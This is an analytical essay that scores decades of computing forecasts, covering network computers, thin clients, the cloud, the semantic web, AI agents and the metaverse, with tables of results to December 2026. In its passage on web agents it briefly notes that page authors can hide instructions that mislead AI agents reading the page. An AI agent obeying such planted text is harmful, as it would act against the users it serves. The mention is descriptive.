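The network computer lost its price advantage first. The average home PC cost about $2,000 in 1996, but PCs for less than $1,000 were common by 1999. PC makers had read the same studies of support costs that Oracle used in its sales pitch, and they responded with lower prices and stripped-down Windows terminals. Network computers arrived late and cost more than promised. Sun promised its JavaStation for under $500 in 1996 but reached that price only in 1998.

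Network connections and software were not ready either. A home user with a modem would have waited minutes for a program that a hard disk could load in seconds. Offices had faster networks, but Java was too immature to replace the programs people used at work, and one manufacturer of Java machines could not sell any. FedEx, Saab and other companies that had been showcases for the idea went back to cheap PCs. IBM did best, selling network computers to customers who wanted to replace old mainframe terminals, one of the two groups INPUT had picked out.

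Despite the publicity, not everyone expected the network computer to succeed. IBM, Apple and Netscape backed it, and Sun Microsystems' *Introducing JavaStation* (1996) counted nearly 400 independent software developers among its supporters. But Microsoft and others argued in 1996 that buyers were used to what a full PC could do, and most research firms expected a modest market or none. The optimistic forecast came from companies that Microsoft was beating. INPUT's forecast, a compromise between the two sides, was closer than Ellison's but still far too high. Five years after INPUT's target date, thin clients still made up only about 1% of desktops.

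### A second wave in 2005

That 1% figure comes from Network Computing's *Here We Go Again* (2005), which reported a new campaign by thin-client makers. John Kish, chief executive of the market leader, Wyse Technology, predicted that thin clients would eventually make up 85% of desktops. The research firm IDC forecast sales of 2.4 million units in 2005, up 46% from 2004, and 5.3 million in 2006.

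The arguments for thin clients were better than in 1996. Large offices were moving to 100-megabit networks, more programs ran on the web, and losing a thin client was less of a risk because it stored no data. The city of Dayton, Ohio, reported saving more than $1.5 million on services and support. But some PCs cost $300 by then, while thin clients ranged from about $200 to more than $500, and few offices would give up a general-purpose machine to save $100 on the purchase.

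Kish gave no date, so his forecast could still come true, but it had not by December 2026. The nearest current measure is the use of virtual desktops, which are complete Windows desktops that run on a server and appear on the user's screen. The research firm Gartner estimated that virtual desktops were the main workspace for 10% of workers in 2019 and forecast 20% by 2027, according to Virtualization Review's *Gartner* (2025). Many of those workers open the virtual desktop on an ordinary PC, so the share using thin clients must be smaller. Gartner also expected virtual desktops to be cost-effective for 95% of workers by 2027, almost five times the share it expected to use them as their main workspace. This gap shows a weakness in INPUT's argument from support costs, because an office can know that central computing is cheaper and still prefer PCs.

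### What moved to servers after 2005

Software did move to servers, mainly through the web browser. When someone opens a web-based word processor, the server sends a program to the browser, which runs it on the user's machine and saves the document on the server. Ellison had described almost exactly this in 1995, including the automatic updates. But the programs are mostly in JavaScript, which is a different language from Java, and they run on full PCs.

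Companies also began to rent servers. Amazon, a retailer with large data centres, started selling computing by the hour in 2006, so Greenberger's guess that a big user of computers might run the utility was a good one. Customers spent $143 billion on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, 67% of it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Channelwise's *SaaS, AI to drive public cloud spending above $1trn in 2026* reported that IDC expected spending on all public cloud services, including software, to pass $1 trillion that year. But the move is far from complete. The research firm Omdia estimated that 36% of computing workloads ran in the cloud in 2025, the same share that companies ran on their own premises, according to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*.

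Smartphones combined local and central computing. A phone keeps its owner's mail, photographs and maps on servers, but it also stores its own programs and has a far faster processor than any PC of 1996. Local power lets it respond to touch without waiting for the network, process pictures from its camera and keep working when the signal drops. Engineers could put that much power in a phone because chips kept getting cheaper, and fast mobile networks made the link to servers practical. Advocates of the computer utility and the network computer had assumed that a better network would make a powerful device unnecessary.

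Google's Chromebook, a cheap laptop built around a web browser, is the closest descendant of the network computer. Smith points out that Eric Schmidt, who promoted networked computers as Sun's chief scientist in 1995, was running Google when it developed the Chromebook. In 2021, when schools were buying laptops for remote lessons, manufacturers shipped about 37 million Chromebooks, roughly a tenth of all PCs shipped that year. Sales then fell sharply.

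Large AI models, such as language models, are now the strongest case for central computing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of fast memory, about 60 times what an ordinary laptop has. One person would use a private copy for only a small part of the day, while a server can answer many people at once. The question and answer are usually a few kilobytes of text, which even a 1996 modem could have carried. Most use of large models therefore takes place in data centres, and suppliers often charge by the amount of text processed, much as the utility's advocates imagined. Gartner (2026) forecast that customers would spend $287 billion on rented infrastructure in 2026, including $42 billion on infrastructure designed for AI.

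Some AI runs locally. Gartner (2025) estimated that PCs with a built-in AI chip would make up 31% of shipments in 2025, up from 15% in 2024. These chips can run small models, which helps when data is private or the connection is poor, but the largest models are far too big for them.

The data centres are also making PCs more expensive, because they compete with PC makers for memory chips. The memory and storage in a typical PC have risen in cost by $90 to $165 since early 2025, according to Barchart's *Omdia*. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reported that worldwide PC shipments fell 20.1% in the third quarter of 2026. IDC expected an 11.3% fall for the whole year and, according to Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026), another 11.2% in 2027, with affordable machines hit hardest. This is the first time in decades that the price of a main component has favoured central computing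 so strongly, but it has not yet revived the terminal. Manufacturers shipped 284.7 million PCs in 2025, according to IDC figures in IT-Online (2026), and if both forecasts are right they will still ship about 224 million in 2027, two and a half times as many as in 1997.

### Scoring the claims

Ellison's forecast contains three claims that people often treat as one. The first row for Ellison below is dated 2000 because his sales forecasts were for that year.

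| Claim | Forecaster | Kind | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing service will be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964 | Greenberger | Adoption and timing | Late by about 15 years |
| Data centres will sell computing to the general public by 1976 | Irwin | Industry and timing | Late by decades |
| Software and data will move to servers | Ellison | Industry (where the computing happens) | Late: small in 2000, widespread in the 2010s, still incomplete |
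| The PC will give way to a cheap terminal by 2000 | Ellison | Mechanism and adoption | Failed: annual PC sales tripled between 1997 and 2025 |
| Oracle and Sun will displace Microsoft | Ellison | Industry (who controls it) | Failed |
| Internet appliances will take 15% of PC sales by 2000 | INPUT | Adoption | Failed by a factor of more than ten |
| Network computers will not be a significant market before 2000 | Dataquest | Adoption and timing | Held |
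| Thin clients will eventually be 85% of desktops | Kish | Adoption | Failed so far |

Greenberger's prediction came true late. About four in five American homes had a telephone in 1964, and home internet access reached that level only in the mid-2010s.

The claim about Microsoft failed, although Microsoft did lose control of the device most people use, because most phones run Google's or Apple's software. Microsoft moved its products to servers and became the second-largest cloud supplier, with 20% of the market in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Oracle, which bought Sun in 2010, was far behind. Java did spread to billions of small networked devices, because Google had used it to build its Android phone system. Oracle sued Google over this use of Java and lost after a decade of litigation.

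### Whether this stretches the forecast

Calling any of this a success may look like rewriting the forecast to fit the outcome, and some of Ellison's defenders do rewrite it. In late 1999 a column in IndustryWeek, *Viewpoint*, argued that much of what he foresaw had happened or soon would, because PalmPilots and mobile phones were becoming network computers. According to the column, he had predicted devices for $200 or less and more non-PC devices than PCs on the internet. Records from the time show that he predicted a terminal for $400 to $500 that would make up a majority of machines sold. Smith's verdict that Ellison "was just early" also rewrites the forecast, since a smartphone is not a cheap terminal that leaves its computing to a server, and many phones cost more than a PC.

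Ellison's claim about software was more clearly right. He said in October 1995 that software would be kept on central servers and that users would always have the latest version, which is how web-based spreadsheets work today. The claim is still rated only "late", and it was the easier of his predictions because most PCs were already on a network of some kind in 1995.

People who acted on the separate claims at the time got different results. Companies that tried the cheap terminals went back to PCs within a couple of years. Marc Benioff, a former Oracle executive, founded Salesforce in 1999 with Ellison among his investors. Salesforce ran its sales software on central servers, customers reached it through a browser on the PCs they already owned, and the company became one of the world's largest software suppliers.

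## The semantic web, 1998 to 2026

In the 1990s people wrote almost everything on the web for other people to read. A browser could tell a heading from a link, but no program could reliably work out that one line on a clinic's page named a doctor and another gave the days that doctor worked. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web in 1989, wanted publishers to label their pages in a way that programs could interpret. He set out a plan for this "semantic web" in 1998, and early versions of the standards for these labels appeared the same year.

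*The Semantic Web*, a 2001 Scientific American article by Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, describes an imaginary brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs physical therapy. Lucy has her software agent, a program that acts for her, arrange the appointments. It gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the mother's insurance covers, and compares their free appointments with Pete's and Lucy's calendars. Pete dislikes the first plan because the hospital is across town, so his own agent searches again with stricter conditions and finds a closer clinic.

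Berners-Lee and his co-authors thought the semantic web would need no great advance in artificial intelligence, though they expected some agents to use AI for complicated jobs. They imagined a clinic's office manager who had never studied computer science adding the labels with ready-made software. They said the system would be as decentralised as possible and would bring significant new abilities "in the near future".

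### From a statement to an inference

The labels are short statements in a standard format, the Resource Description Framework (RDF). Each has a subject, a predicate and an object, like a simple sentence. Each subject and predicate has its own identifier, which looks like a web address, so that two programs can tell whether they mean the same thing. Berners-Lee and colleagues illustrated the need for this with a firm that sends clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. The clowns turn up at post office boxes, because the "address" in the firm's records is where it sends bills. Giving billing addresses and street addresses different identifiers prevents this mistake.

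Suppose two publishers have made these statements:

- Cornell University's address | uses the city code | Ithaca
- Ithaca | is associated with the state code | New York

Neither statement gives the state that Cornell is in. To find it, a program needs an *ontology*, a file that defines a set of terms and the relations between them. An ontology might define an address as a type of location, and it can also contain rules. The article gives one, under which an address takes its state code from the city code it uses. Cornell's address uses the code for Ithaca, and Ithaca goes with New York, so the program can add a third statement:

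- Cornell University's address | has the state code | New York

If another statement places New York in the United States, the program can also format the address in the American way. A second database may use "postal code" where the first uses "zip code", but if an ontology declares the two terms equivalent, the same rules work on both databases.

This is the forward chaining used in expert systems, except that the facts and rules come from publishers who may never have heard of one another. Lucy's errand needs a long chain of such steps, and every publisher in the chain must have labelled its data correctly. If the errand depends on five sources, each with an independent 80% chance of being usable, it succeeds only about a third of the time.

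### Will people label their pages honestly?

*Metacrap* (Doctorow, 2001) called a world of reliable labels a pipe dream and listed seven "insurmountable" obstacles. People lie, especially when competing for customers. They are lazy and careless, and they judge themselves badly. Categories are not neutral, any measure favours whoever scores well on it, and people can always describe the same thing in more than one way. Doctorow's best evidence came from eBay, where sellers lose money if buyers cannot find their goods, yet a search for "plam" turned up nine listings for "Plam Pilots".

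In 2011, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling things such as products, recipes and events. A site that uses it may get a search result with a picture or a star rating, and so more visitors. Hogan's *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On* reports that more than 700,000 websites had schema.org labels by 2014. JSON-LD, a format that many sites use for these labels, was on 26.5% of all websites by September 2019, and its share has grown since. Software does much of the labelling from a site's database, so laziness matters less than Doctorow thought.

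Doctorow was right where there was no reward. From 2006, researchers persuaded governments, broadcasters and universities to publish "linked data", collections of RDF statements that refer to one another, by suggesting that useful applications would follow. Few such applications appeared, and by 2013 about 29% of 427 public services for querying the data had gone offline. In May 2019 Hogan surveyed 113 people, mostly through the semantic web's own mailing list, and 74 agreed that there were too few incentives to adopt the technology, while 20 disagreed.

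Careless errors were common too. In an earlier check of four million RDF documents, Hogan and others found 301,000 logical inconsistencies, of which 294,000 involved values of the wrong type, such as a badly written date. Lying is harder to measure. Search companies deal with it by ignoring labels they distrust and penalising sites that mislabel their pages. This works fairly well, but it lets a handful of companies decide which labels count, unlike the decentralised system proposed in 2001.

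Doctorow also predicted that information people leave behind without meaning to label anything would be more reliable than deliberate labels. His example was Google, which treats a link to a page as a sign that somebody thinks the page is important. That approach beat hand-made web directories, and the forecast has held.

### Can people share categories?

Shirky (2003), in *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview*, argued that this kind of reasoning would lead to false conclusions. Shirky, who wrote about the internet, lived in Brooklyn but did not have a Brooklyn accent. From "the creator of shirky.com lives in Brooklyn" and "people who live in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent", a program would wrongly conclude that he did. The inference has much the same form as the one about Ithaca. People know that the second statement is a loose generalisation, but a program could not tell this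 from the statement's form. If the program had to check each statement against others that supplied the context, those would need context too, and the checking would never end.

Shirky's other argument was that every set of categories expresses a view of the world. The Soviet library system began with the classic works of Marxism-Leninism. Melvil Dewey's system put all books on non-Christian religions in a single class at the end of its religion section. Nobody can map one neatly onto the other, so he thought any global ontology was bound to fail.

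Even people close to the project conceded part of this. McDermott (2003), the Yale researcher who had warned in 1984 about expectations for AI, thought Shirky underestimated the need for rules in jobs like converting data from one type to another, but he also thought many semantic web researchers expected too much from deduction. Dan Brickley, who had co-written one of the RDF standards, replied that the rules were only a bonus and the real goal was to put data on the web (quoted in Newman (2003)). That is a much easier goal than Lucy's errand, which depends on agents drawing conclusions.

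No global ontology exists in 2026. But Shirky overstated his case when he used a universal standard for describing genes as an example, which he thought impossible because biologists still disagreed about what a gene is. The Gene Ontology, which biologists began in 1998, became a standard way to describe what genes do without settling that question. Hospitals similarly use SNOMED CT, a large shared vocabulary of medical terms, in electronic records. Biologists and hospitals each had a strong reason to agree and a limited subject. Shirky had allowed for this when he wrote that a narrow group can agree on a lot and a broad group on a little. Schema.org is an example of broad agreement on something simple.

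He ended by predicting, correctly but without giving a date, that much of the semantic web's promised value would come anyway, a bit at a time, from people acting in their own interest and ignoring global ontologies.

### Learning the meaning from text

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, offered an alternative in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They pointed out that labels leave most of the problem of meaning unsolved. A table column may be correctly labelled as company names, but hundreds of businesses are called Joe's Pizza, and "HP" could mean Hewlett-Packard or the drilling company Helmerich & Payne. They also thought that hand-coding knowledge for a trillion web pages was far too expensive, that competing firms would each promote their own ontology, and that nobody had a dependable way to reason from false statements.

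"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) proposed that programs should learn meanings from the text and tables people had already published. For example, a program can collect the column headings from millions of web tables. "Company" and "Company Name" rarely appear in the same table, but they tend to appear beside the same other headings, such as "Location" and "Stock Price". The program infers that they mean the same thing, and can check by comparing the entries in the two columns. With an ontology, its author would have had to declare the two headings equivalent. Researchers had already extracted 2.5 million distinct sets of headings from 150 million tables.

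Halevy and colleagues' general advice, to learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text, was the most accurate claim about mechanism that anyone made about the semantic web. Developers now begin training language models this way. The more specific advice turned out worse. Halevy and colleagues recommended storing the frequencies of words and short phrases, and warned against abstract representations that do not correspond to words, which they said were hard to learn and tended to lose information. Language models consist almost entirely of such representations, in the form of billions of learned numbers.

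### What 895 people expected in 2010

Forecasts about the semantic web are unusual because a survey recorded how opinion was divided. For *The Fate of the Semantic Web* (2010), Anderson and Rainie asked internet experts and other interested people, between December 2009 and January 2010, to choose between two statements about 2020. The first was that the semantic web would not be as effective as its creators had hoped and average users would not have noticed much difference. The second was that it would have been achieved to a significant degree and would clearly have made a difference to average users.

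| | All respondents (895) | Longtime experts (371) |
|---|---|---|
| Will fall short by 2020 | 47% | 52% |
| Will largely succeed by 2020 | 41% | 38% |
| No answer | 12% | 10% |

The pessimists were right. In Hogan's 2019 survey, people rated how far the 2001 vision had been realised, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Sixty chose 1 or 2, 44 chose 3, eight chose 4 and nobody chose 5. Most respondents worked in the field and had reason to be generous. The half of the statement about average users is more debatable. By 2020 people were used to seeing boxes of facts beside their search results, and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa drew on semantic web data, though few users would have known where any of this came from.

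Treating the votes as a probability gives a measure of the group's accuracy. Of those who answered, 53% expected the vision to fall short. The Brier score, which forecasting researchers use to measure accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. The whole group scores 0.22 and the longtime experts 0.18. This measure is rough because a group that splits evenly may consist of people who are all certain. The sample was also not random, and Anderson and Rainie mainly wanted the written comments. Still, the experts did only slightly better than guessing on a question that had already been open for a decade.

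Hogan describes a long-standing consensus among semantic web researchers that the project would eventually succeed. In 2006, for instance, leading figures in the field expected the semantic web to arrive once the standards were well established. The survey shows that the wider group of internet experts did not share that confidence, so anyone who spoke only to researchers in the field would have misjudged informed opinion.

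Some of the comments were better predictions than either statement. Hal Eisen, an engineering manager at the search company Ask.com, wrote that AI would certainly accomplish many, perhaps all, of the semantic web's goals, but that the semantic web was the wrong mechanism. César Córcoles of the Open University of Catalonia expected programs to get meaning from data mining and other statistical techniques. Both were right, though most of what they described had not happened by 2020.

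Insiders were still discounting this possibility nine years later. In Hogan's survey, 73 of 113 respondents disagreed with the criticism that machine learning would make the semantic web redundant, and 17 agreed. Hogan gave arguments on both sides, and the best one against the criticism was that doing Lucy's errand on a web without labels would require an unprecedented, general form of AI. That was a fair description of the technology in 2019, but it stopped being true within about five years.

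### What survived

Researchers in the field have changed their emphasis at least twice, from ontologies in the early 2000s to linked data in 2006 and then, in 2012, to knowledge graphs, which are large databases of things and the relations between them. Google launched its Knowledge Graph that year and uses it to fill the box beside the search results for a famous person. Microsoft, Amazon, eBay and other companies have built their own. A knowledge graph resembles the RDF statements of 2001, but one company usually owns it, controls its quality and keeps most of it private.

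The best open example is Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit much as they edit Wikipedia. It has more than 100 million entries, and by early 2018 its public query service was handling 3.8 million queries a day. When Hogan asked for the semantic web's main successes, people most often named schema.org (32 mentions), followed by Wikidata and knowledge graphs (24 each). In all three, a central organisation or community maintains a shared vocabulary or database. Almost nobody runs a personal agent that moves between independently labelled sites.

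Friend of a Friend was a vocabulary that let people describe their acquaintances on their own web pages. One respondent to Anderson and Rainie's survey said it had a little over a million users in 2010, when about half a billion people were on social networks. The social networks didn't require users to know about ontologies, and they kept the data themselves.

### Agents that read ordinary pages

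Software that runs errands on the web reached the public in the mid-2020s. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It used screenshots to view web pages and a virtual mouse and keyboard to click, scroll and fill in forms. Several companies now sell agents that make bookings and purchases for ordinary subscribers. An agent given Lucy's errand would read the insurer's list, the clinics' pages and the reviews much as she would. The pages need no special labels, because the language model inside the agent has learned from text what "accepting new patients" means.

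Some semantic web researchers noticed the resemblance early. In *Semantic Web: Past, Present, and Future*, Scherp, Groener and colleagues (2024) compared Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on the language model GPT-4, with the agents of 2001. They reported that the chatbot could write and run formal queries on semantic web databases. They based this on a short exchange in which they asked the chatbot whether and how it did so, which is weak evidence because chatbots often describe their own workings wrongly. But developers do connect language models to such databases, which gives the models facts to check their answers against.

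Structured interfaces are still used because an agent that clicks through pages is slow and can misread them, while a direct request to a site's database gets an exact reply. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which other large AI companies soon adopted. A service that uses it gives the agent a list of the actions it offers, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs. Berners-Lee and colleagues had expected something similar, with services advertising what they could do in directories like the Yellow Pages, but they thought agents would reach a common understanding by exchanging ontologies. Instead, the model reads the description and infers, for example, that a "postcode" is a zip code.

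The semantic web's labels are also useful to AI agents. Ramanathan Guha had worked on Cyc, co-written an early RDF standard and helped found schema.org. In 2025, at Microsoft, he introduced NLWeb, which lets people and agents question a website in ordinary language. It relies heavily on schema.org labels that the site already has.

Payment has turned out to need more structure than Shirky expected. He mocked an official example of buying a book over the semantic web because it skipped the hard part, finding the right book, and described the easy part, paying, at length. Paying is easy for a person with a credit card, but when an agent pays, the shop and the bank need evidence that the customer authorised the purchase. In September 2025, Google published a protocol for such purchases, and so did OpenAI, working with the payments company Stripe.

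Doctorow's and Halevy's warnings about dishonesty and competition still apply. A web page's author can hide instructions in the text to mislead an AI agent that reads it, and developers have no complete defence. Online shops may also want customers to visit their sites themselves, so that they see the advertisements. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users.

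### Scoring the vision and its critics

| Claim | Forecaster | Kind | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agents will run errands such as booking a doctor | Berners-Lee and colleagues | Function | Held from about 2025; "near future" is too vague to score |
| Labels and rules will make this possible without a great advance in AI | Berners-Lee and colleagues | Mechanism | Failed |
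| Ordinary staff will label their pages with ready-made software | Berners-Lee and colleagues | Adoption | Held for simple labels, mostly added automatically |
| The system will be as decentralised as possible | Berners-Lee and colleagues | Industry | Failed: a few companies and communities run the main parts |
| Reliable labels across the whole web are unattainable | Doctorow | Adoption | Held, though far more people label pages than he expected |
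| A global ontology will fail | Shirky | Mechanism | Held |
| Programs will do better to learn meaning from unlabelled text | Halevy and colleagues | Mechanism | Held |
| They should store words and phrases, not abstract representations | Halevy and colleagues | Mechanism | Failed |
| The vision will fall short by 2020 | 47% of survey respondents, against 41% | Adoption and timing | Held |

Many of the critics who were right to doubt the semantic web's system of labels also doubted that software would soon be able to do the errands the labels were meant to make possible. Chris Dede, a professor of learning technologies at Harvard, told Anderson and Rainie in 2010 that the vision rested on very hard problems in AI. After so little progress in previous decades, he saw no reason to expect breakthroughs in the next one. In 2012, neural networks began to overtake older methods of recognising images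 and speech. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft Research called the semantic web the latest in a long line of futile AI projects and did not expect to see it by 2030 either. He will probably be right about the labels, but agents that could do the errands were on sale in 2025.

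## The metaverse, 2003 to 2026

The metaverse, like the semantic web, was proposed as a successor to the web of pages. It would be a single virtual world, always running, where people would work, shop, study and meet. Neal Stephenson coined the word in his 1992 dystopian novel *Snow Crash*, whose characters use special equipment to enter a three-dimensional world under another identity. Forecasters have twice expected large numbers of people to spend part of their lives in such a world, around 2007 and again around 2021. Gartner made the best-known forecast both times.

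### Second Life and the forecast for 2011

The American company Linden Lab opened Second Life in 2003. Each user controlled an avatar, a figure that other users could see, and could buy land, open a shop or get married. Users could also exchange the currency they earned there for dollars.

In April 2007 Gartner predicted that 80% of active internet users would have a "second life" in a virtual world by the end of 2011, though not necessarily in Second Life. Walk (2007), in *Gartner Gets an Avatar*, called this a big statement but not hyperbole, because Gaia Online and Club Penguin, which attracted teenagers and children, were growing fast. Walk had coined the name Second Life at Linden Lab, and so was not a neutral judge.

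The rest of Gartner's announcement was more cautious, according to iTnews' *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011*. The analyst Steve Prentice told companies not to expect profitable business inside most virtual worlds for three years. He said virtual worlds were not games, and that those not built around a game still had far fewer users than online games.

People repeated the forecast's number without its cautions. The management paper *A Second Life for organizations* cited the forecast as a reason for executives to learn about virtual worlds, and applied the 80% to all internet users instead of only active ones. A background page from Elon University called the forecast an estimate from a Gartner study. The same page describes a headline session on the future of the metaverse at a 2007 MIT conference.

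More than two billion people were online by the end of 2011, so 80% of them would have been over 1.6 billion. Facebook, then the largest social network, had 845 million monthly users, and Second Life had about a million. The forecast failed, unless "active" meant only a small minority of internet users. Writers Write's *Gartner Says 50 Million in Virtual Worlds by 2011* (2007) mentions an article that put the expected number at 50 to 60 million. Online games and children's worlds together probably had that many users by 2011, but Prentice had said that games did not count. His advice about profits held up, since few companies had made money in virtual worlds by 2010.

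### Facebook's new name and the trillion-dollar estimates

Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014. In a 2015 memo, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had missed its chance to own a mobile operating system and so had to follow Apple's and Google's rules and pay their commissions. He did not want to miss the next platform, which he thought might be virtual reality (VR). *元宇宙之死* ("The Death of the Metaverse"; 无梦生, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, quotes the memo.

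During the pandemic, offices, classes and concerts moved online, and the metaverse seemed much closer. In October 2021 Zuckerberg renamed the company Meta and said it would put the metaverse ahead of Facebook. He said that within ten years the metaverse would reach a billion people, carry hundreds of billions of dollars of digital commerce and support millions of creators and developers.

Banks and consultancies then published very large estimates. In March 2022 Citigroup put the potential market at $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030, with as many as five billion users. In June McKinsey said the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion in value by 2030. Zuckerberg also spoke of trillions by 2030, and a report that Meta commissioned in 2023 forecast that the metaverse would contribute $760 billion to the American economy by 2035, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost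 $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026).

These numbers depend on what counts as the metaverse. Roughly half of McKinsey's total was online shopping, most of which people could do just as well on an ordinary website. Citigroup included activity on phones, computers and games consoles. The estimates are for 2030, so they are not yet settled, but under a narrow definition they are far out of reach. Roblox, the largest virtual world company, took in $1.7 billion from customers in the third quarter of 2026. Its annual total at that rate would have to grow about 700-fold to reach McKinsey's figure by itself.

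Gartner (2022) predicted on 7 February that by 2026 a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse for work, shopping, education, social life or entertainment. It also expected 30% of the world's organisations to have products and services ready for the metaverse by then. Marty Resnick, a Gartner analyst, said that people already attended virtual classrooms and bought digital land in separate places, and that one environment would eventually bring these activities together. No single company would own this environment, and its economy would run on digital currencies and non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are tradable digital certificates of ownership.

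As in 2007, Gartner was more cautious than its headline suggested, warning companies against investing heavily in any particular metaverse because it was too early to tell which investments would last. The World Economic Forum's *We could be spending an hour a day in the metaverse* left out this warning and called the forecast "a new study", although Gartner's announcement described no data or method. The article also predicted that headset shipments would pass those of games consoles within a couple of years, which did not happen. Sony alone sold about as many PlayStation 5 consoles in the year to March 2024 as Meta had sold headsets in its first four years with the Quest.

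### Scoring the forecast for 2026

Gartner predicted in 2022 that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse. This forecast is easier to score than most because it has a number, a threshold and a date. A quarter of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people is nearly 2.1 billion. The result is the same whether "by 2026" means the start or the end of the year.

The strict test uses Gartner's definition of the metaverse as one persistent shared space that works on any device and that no single vendor owns. Nobody spends an hour a day in such a space because none exists.

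A slightly easier test counts anyone who enters a virtual world through a headset. Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets by March 2023, according to an internal presentation cited in *Meta Is Winding Down Quest 2 & Quest Pro Support Next Year* (Luna, 2026). Even if Meta has sold as many again since then, and a different person uses each headset for an hour a day, that would be only about 40 million people.

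The loose test counts Roblox and Fortnite, games in which people also attend concerts, talk to friends and buy digital clothes. *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that Roblox had 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, down from 152 million a year earlier. Roblox's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports 39.6 billion hours of use in the third quarter of 2025, or about 2.8 hours per user per day. The calculation below assumes that every daily user is a different person who stays for at least an hour, although many users must spend less than the average and some people have more than one account.

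Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, seldom publishes user numbers. It reported 100 million players over the whole of November 2023, an unusually busy month. Treating all of them as daily players and assuming that none also uses Roblox deliberately favors Gartner's prediction.

| What counts as the metaverse | People, counted generously | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner's own definition | None | 0% |
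| Any virtual world entered through a headset | 40 million | 0.5% |
| Roblox | 138 million | 1.7% |
| Roblox and Fortnite | 238 million | 2.9% |
| Gartner's forecast | 2.1 billion | 25% |

The loose version of Gartner's forecast would have needed about 15 platforms the size of Roblox, with no users in common. The forecast implies at least 2.1 billion hours of use a day, while Roblox and Netflix together account for about 0.9 billion. People spent about 135 billion hours on Roblox in the year to August 2026, compared with about 195 billion on Netflix (TSOH Investment Research, *Roblox*, 2026).

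The forecast mainly claimed that separate activities would move into one shared environment, and they have not. An even looser definition of the metaverse, one that included video meetings, online shopping and social media, would make the forecast correct, since far more than a quarter of people spend an hour a day on these. But that was already true in February 2022, so under that definition the forecast would have predicted nothing new.

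The companion forecast, that 30% of organisations would have products "ready for metaverse", is too vague to score.

### What happened at Meta

Reality Labs, Meta's division for headsets, glasses and virtual worlds, lost about $88 billion between late 2020 and mid-2026, by TechSpot's count. It lost $19.2 billion in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*. A further loss of $4.13 billion in the third quarter of 2026 brought the total since late 2020 to about $92 billion. These losses include spending on smart glasses as well as the metaverse, and 无梦生 reports that about 70% of the division's operating spending now goes to wearable devices.

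Meta cut about a tenth of Reality Labs' roughly 15,000 staff in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In February it closed Horizon Workrooms, a VR meeting app it had launched in August 2021. By 2023 Meta was already requiring some of its employees to come into the office three days a week.

Horizon Worlds, Meta's own virtual world, lost its central place more gradually. In March 2026 Meta decided to drop it from VR headsets and keep it only on phones. Days later it partly reversed the decision, saying that only worlds built with its newer software would leave VR. Luna (2026) reported in November, in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*, that an update to the phone app had removed the feed of worlds for some users. Those users could still search for worlds, but the app now opened on a shop for VR games.

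Most of the worlds are moving to a separate phone app called Horizon Create, where people build and play small games with AI tools. *I played with Meta's new AI gaming engine reboot* (Sutrich, 2026) compared it to an Instagram feed of games.

Meta has also changed how it markets VR. In September 2026 it announced the Meta VR Glasses, which weigh about 100 grams and connect by cable to a small computer in the wearer's pocket. They will go on sale in spring 2027 for $1,299.99. Meta (2026) advertises them as a cinema, a courtside seat at sports matches and a workspace, none of which needs a shared world. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs", and would put AI first. Meta expects Reality Labs to lose about $15 billion in 2027, compared with $18–19 billion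 in 2026.

### Rec Room and the other closures of 2026

Rec Room, a social game founded in 2016, shut down on 1 June 2026. More than 150 million people had used it over ten years, and investors had valued the company at $3.5 billion in 2021. Several million people still logged in each month when it announced the closure in March, but its costs had always exceeded its revenue. Users could save their photographs and some of the raw data from the rooms they had built, but nobody could turn that data back into a working room.

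The Japanese company COVER closed its virtual world Holoearth on 28 June, fourteen months after its full release, and customers could not take their purchases with them. In July the American platform Spatial stopped hosting spaces built by ordinary creators. ENGAGE XR, an Irish company that sold virtual classrooms and meeting rooms, suspended trading in its shares on 1 September while its board prepared to wind it up. The company's revenue had fallen from €3.9 million in 2022 to €1.94 million in 2025.

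These closures bear on Gartner's claim that no single vendor would own the metaverse. Each platform kept its users' goods on its own servers, so the goods disappeared or became useless when the company closed. Virtual land had the same weakness. An ordinary plot in The Sandbox, which sold land as NFTs, fell from about $6,773 to $424, according to 无梦生. Meta's planned fees also looked more like an app store's than those of an open economy. In 2022 it tested a scheme that took 47.5% of the price of a digital item, with 30% going to the app store and 25% of the rest to Horizon Worlds.

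Some metaverse products never attracted many paying customers. The Chinese games company ZQGame announced a game about running a distillery in September 2021, and its share price more than quadrupled in two months. By May 2022 it had spent 5.94 million yuan developing the web version. Players had paid 2,444 yuan in total, and only one player paid that month, spending one yuan.

### The case that the forecasts were early

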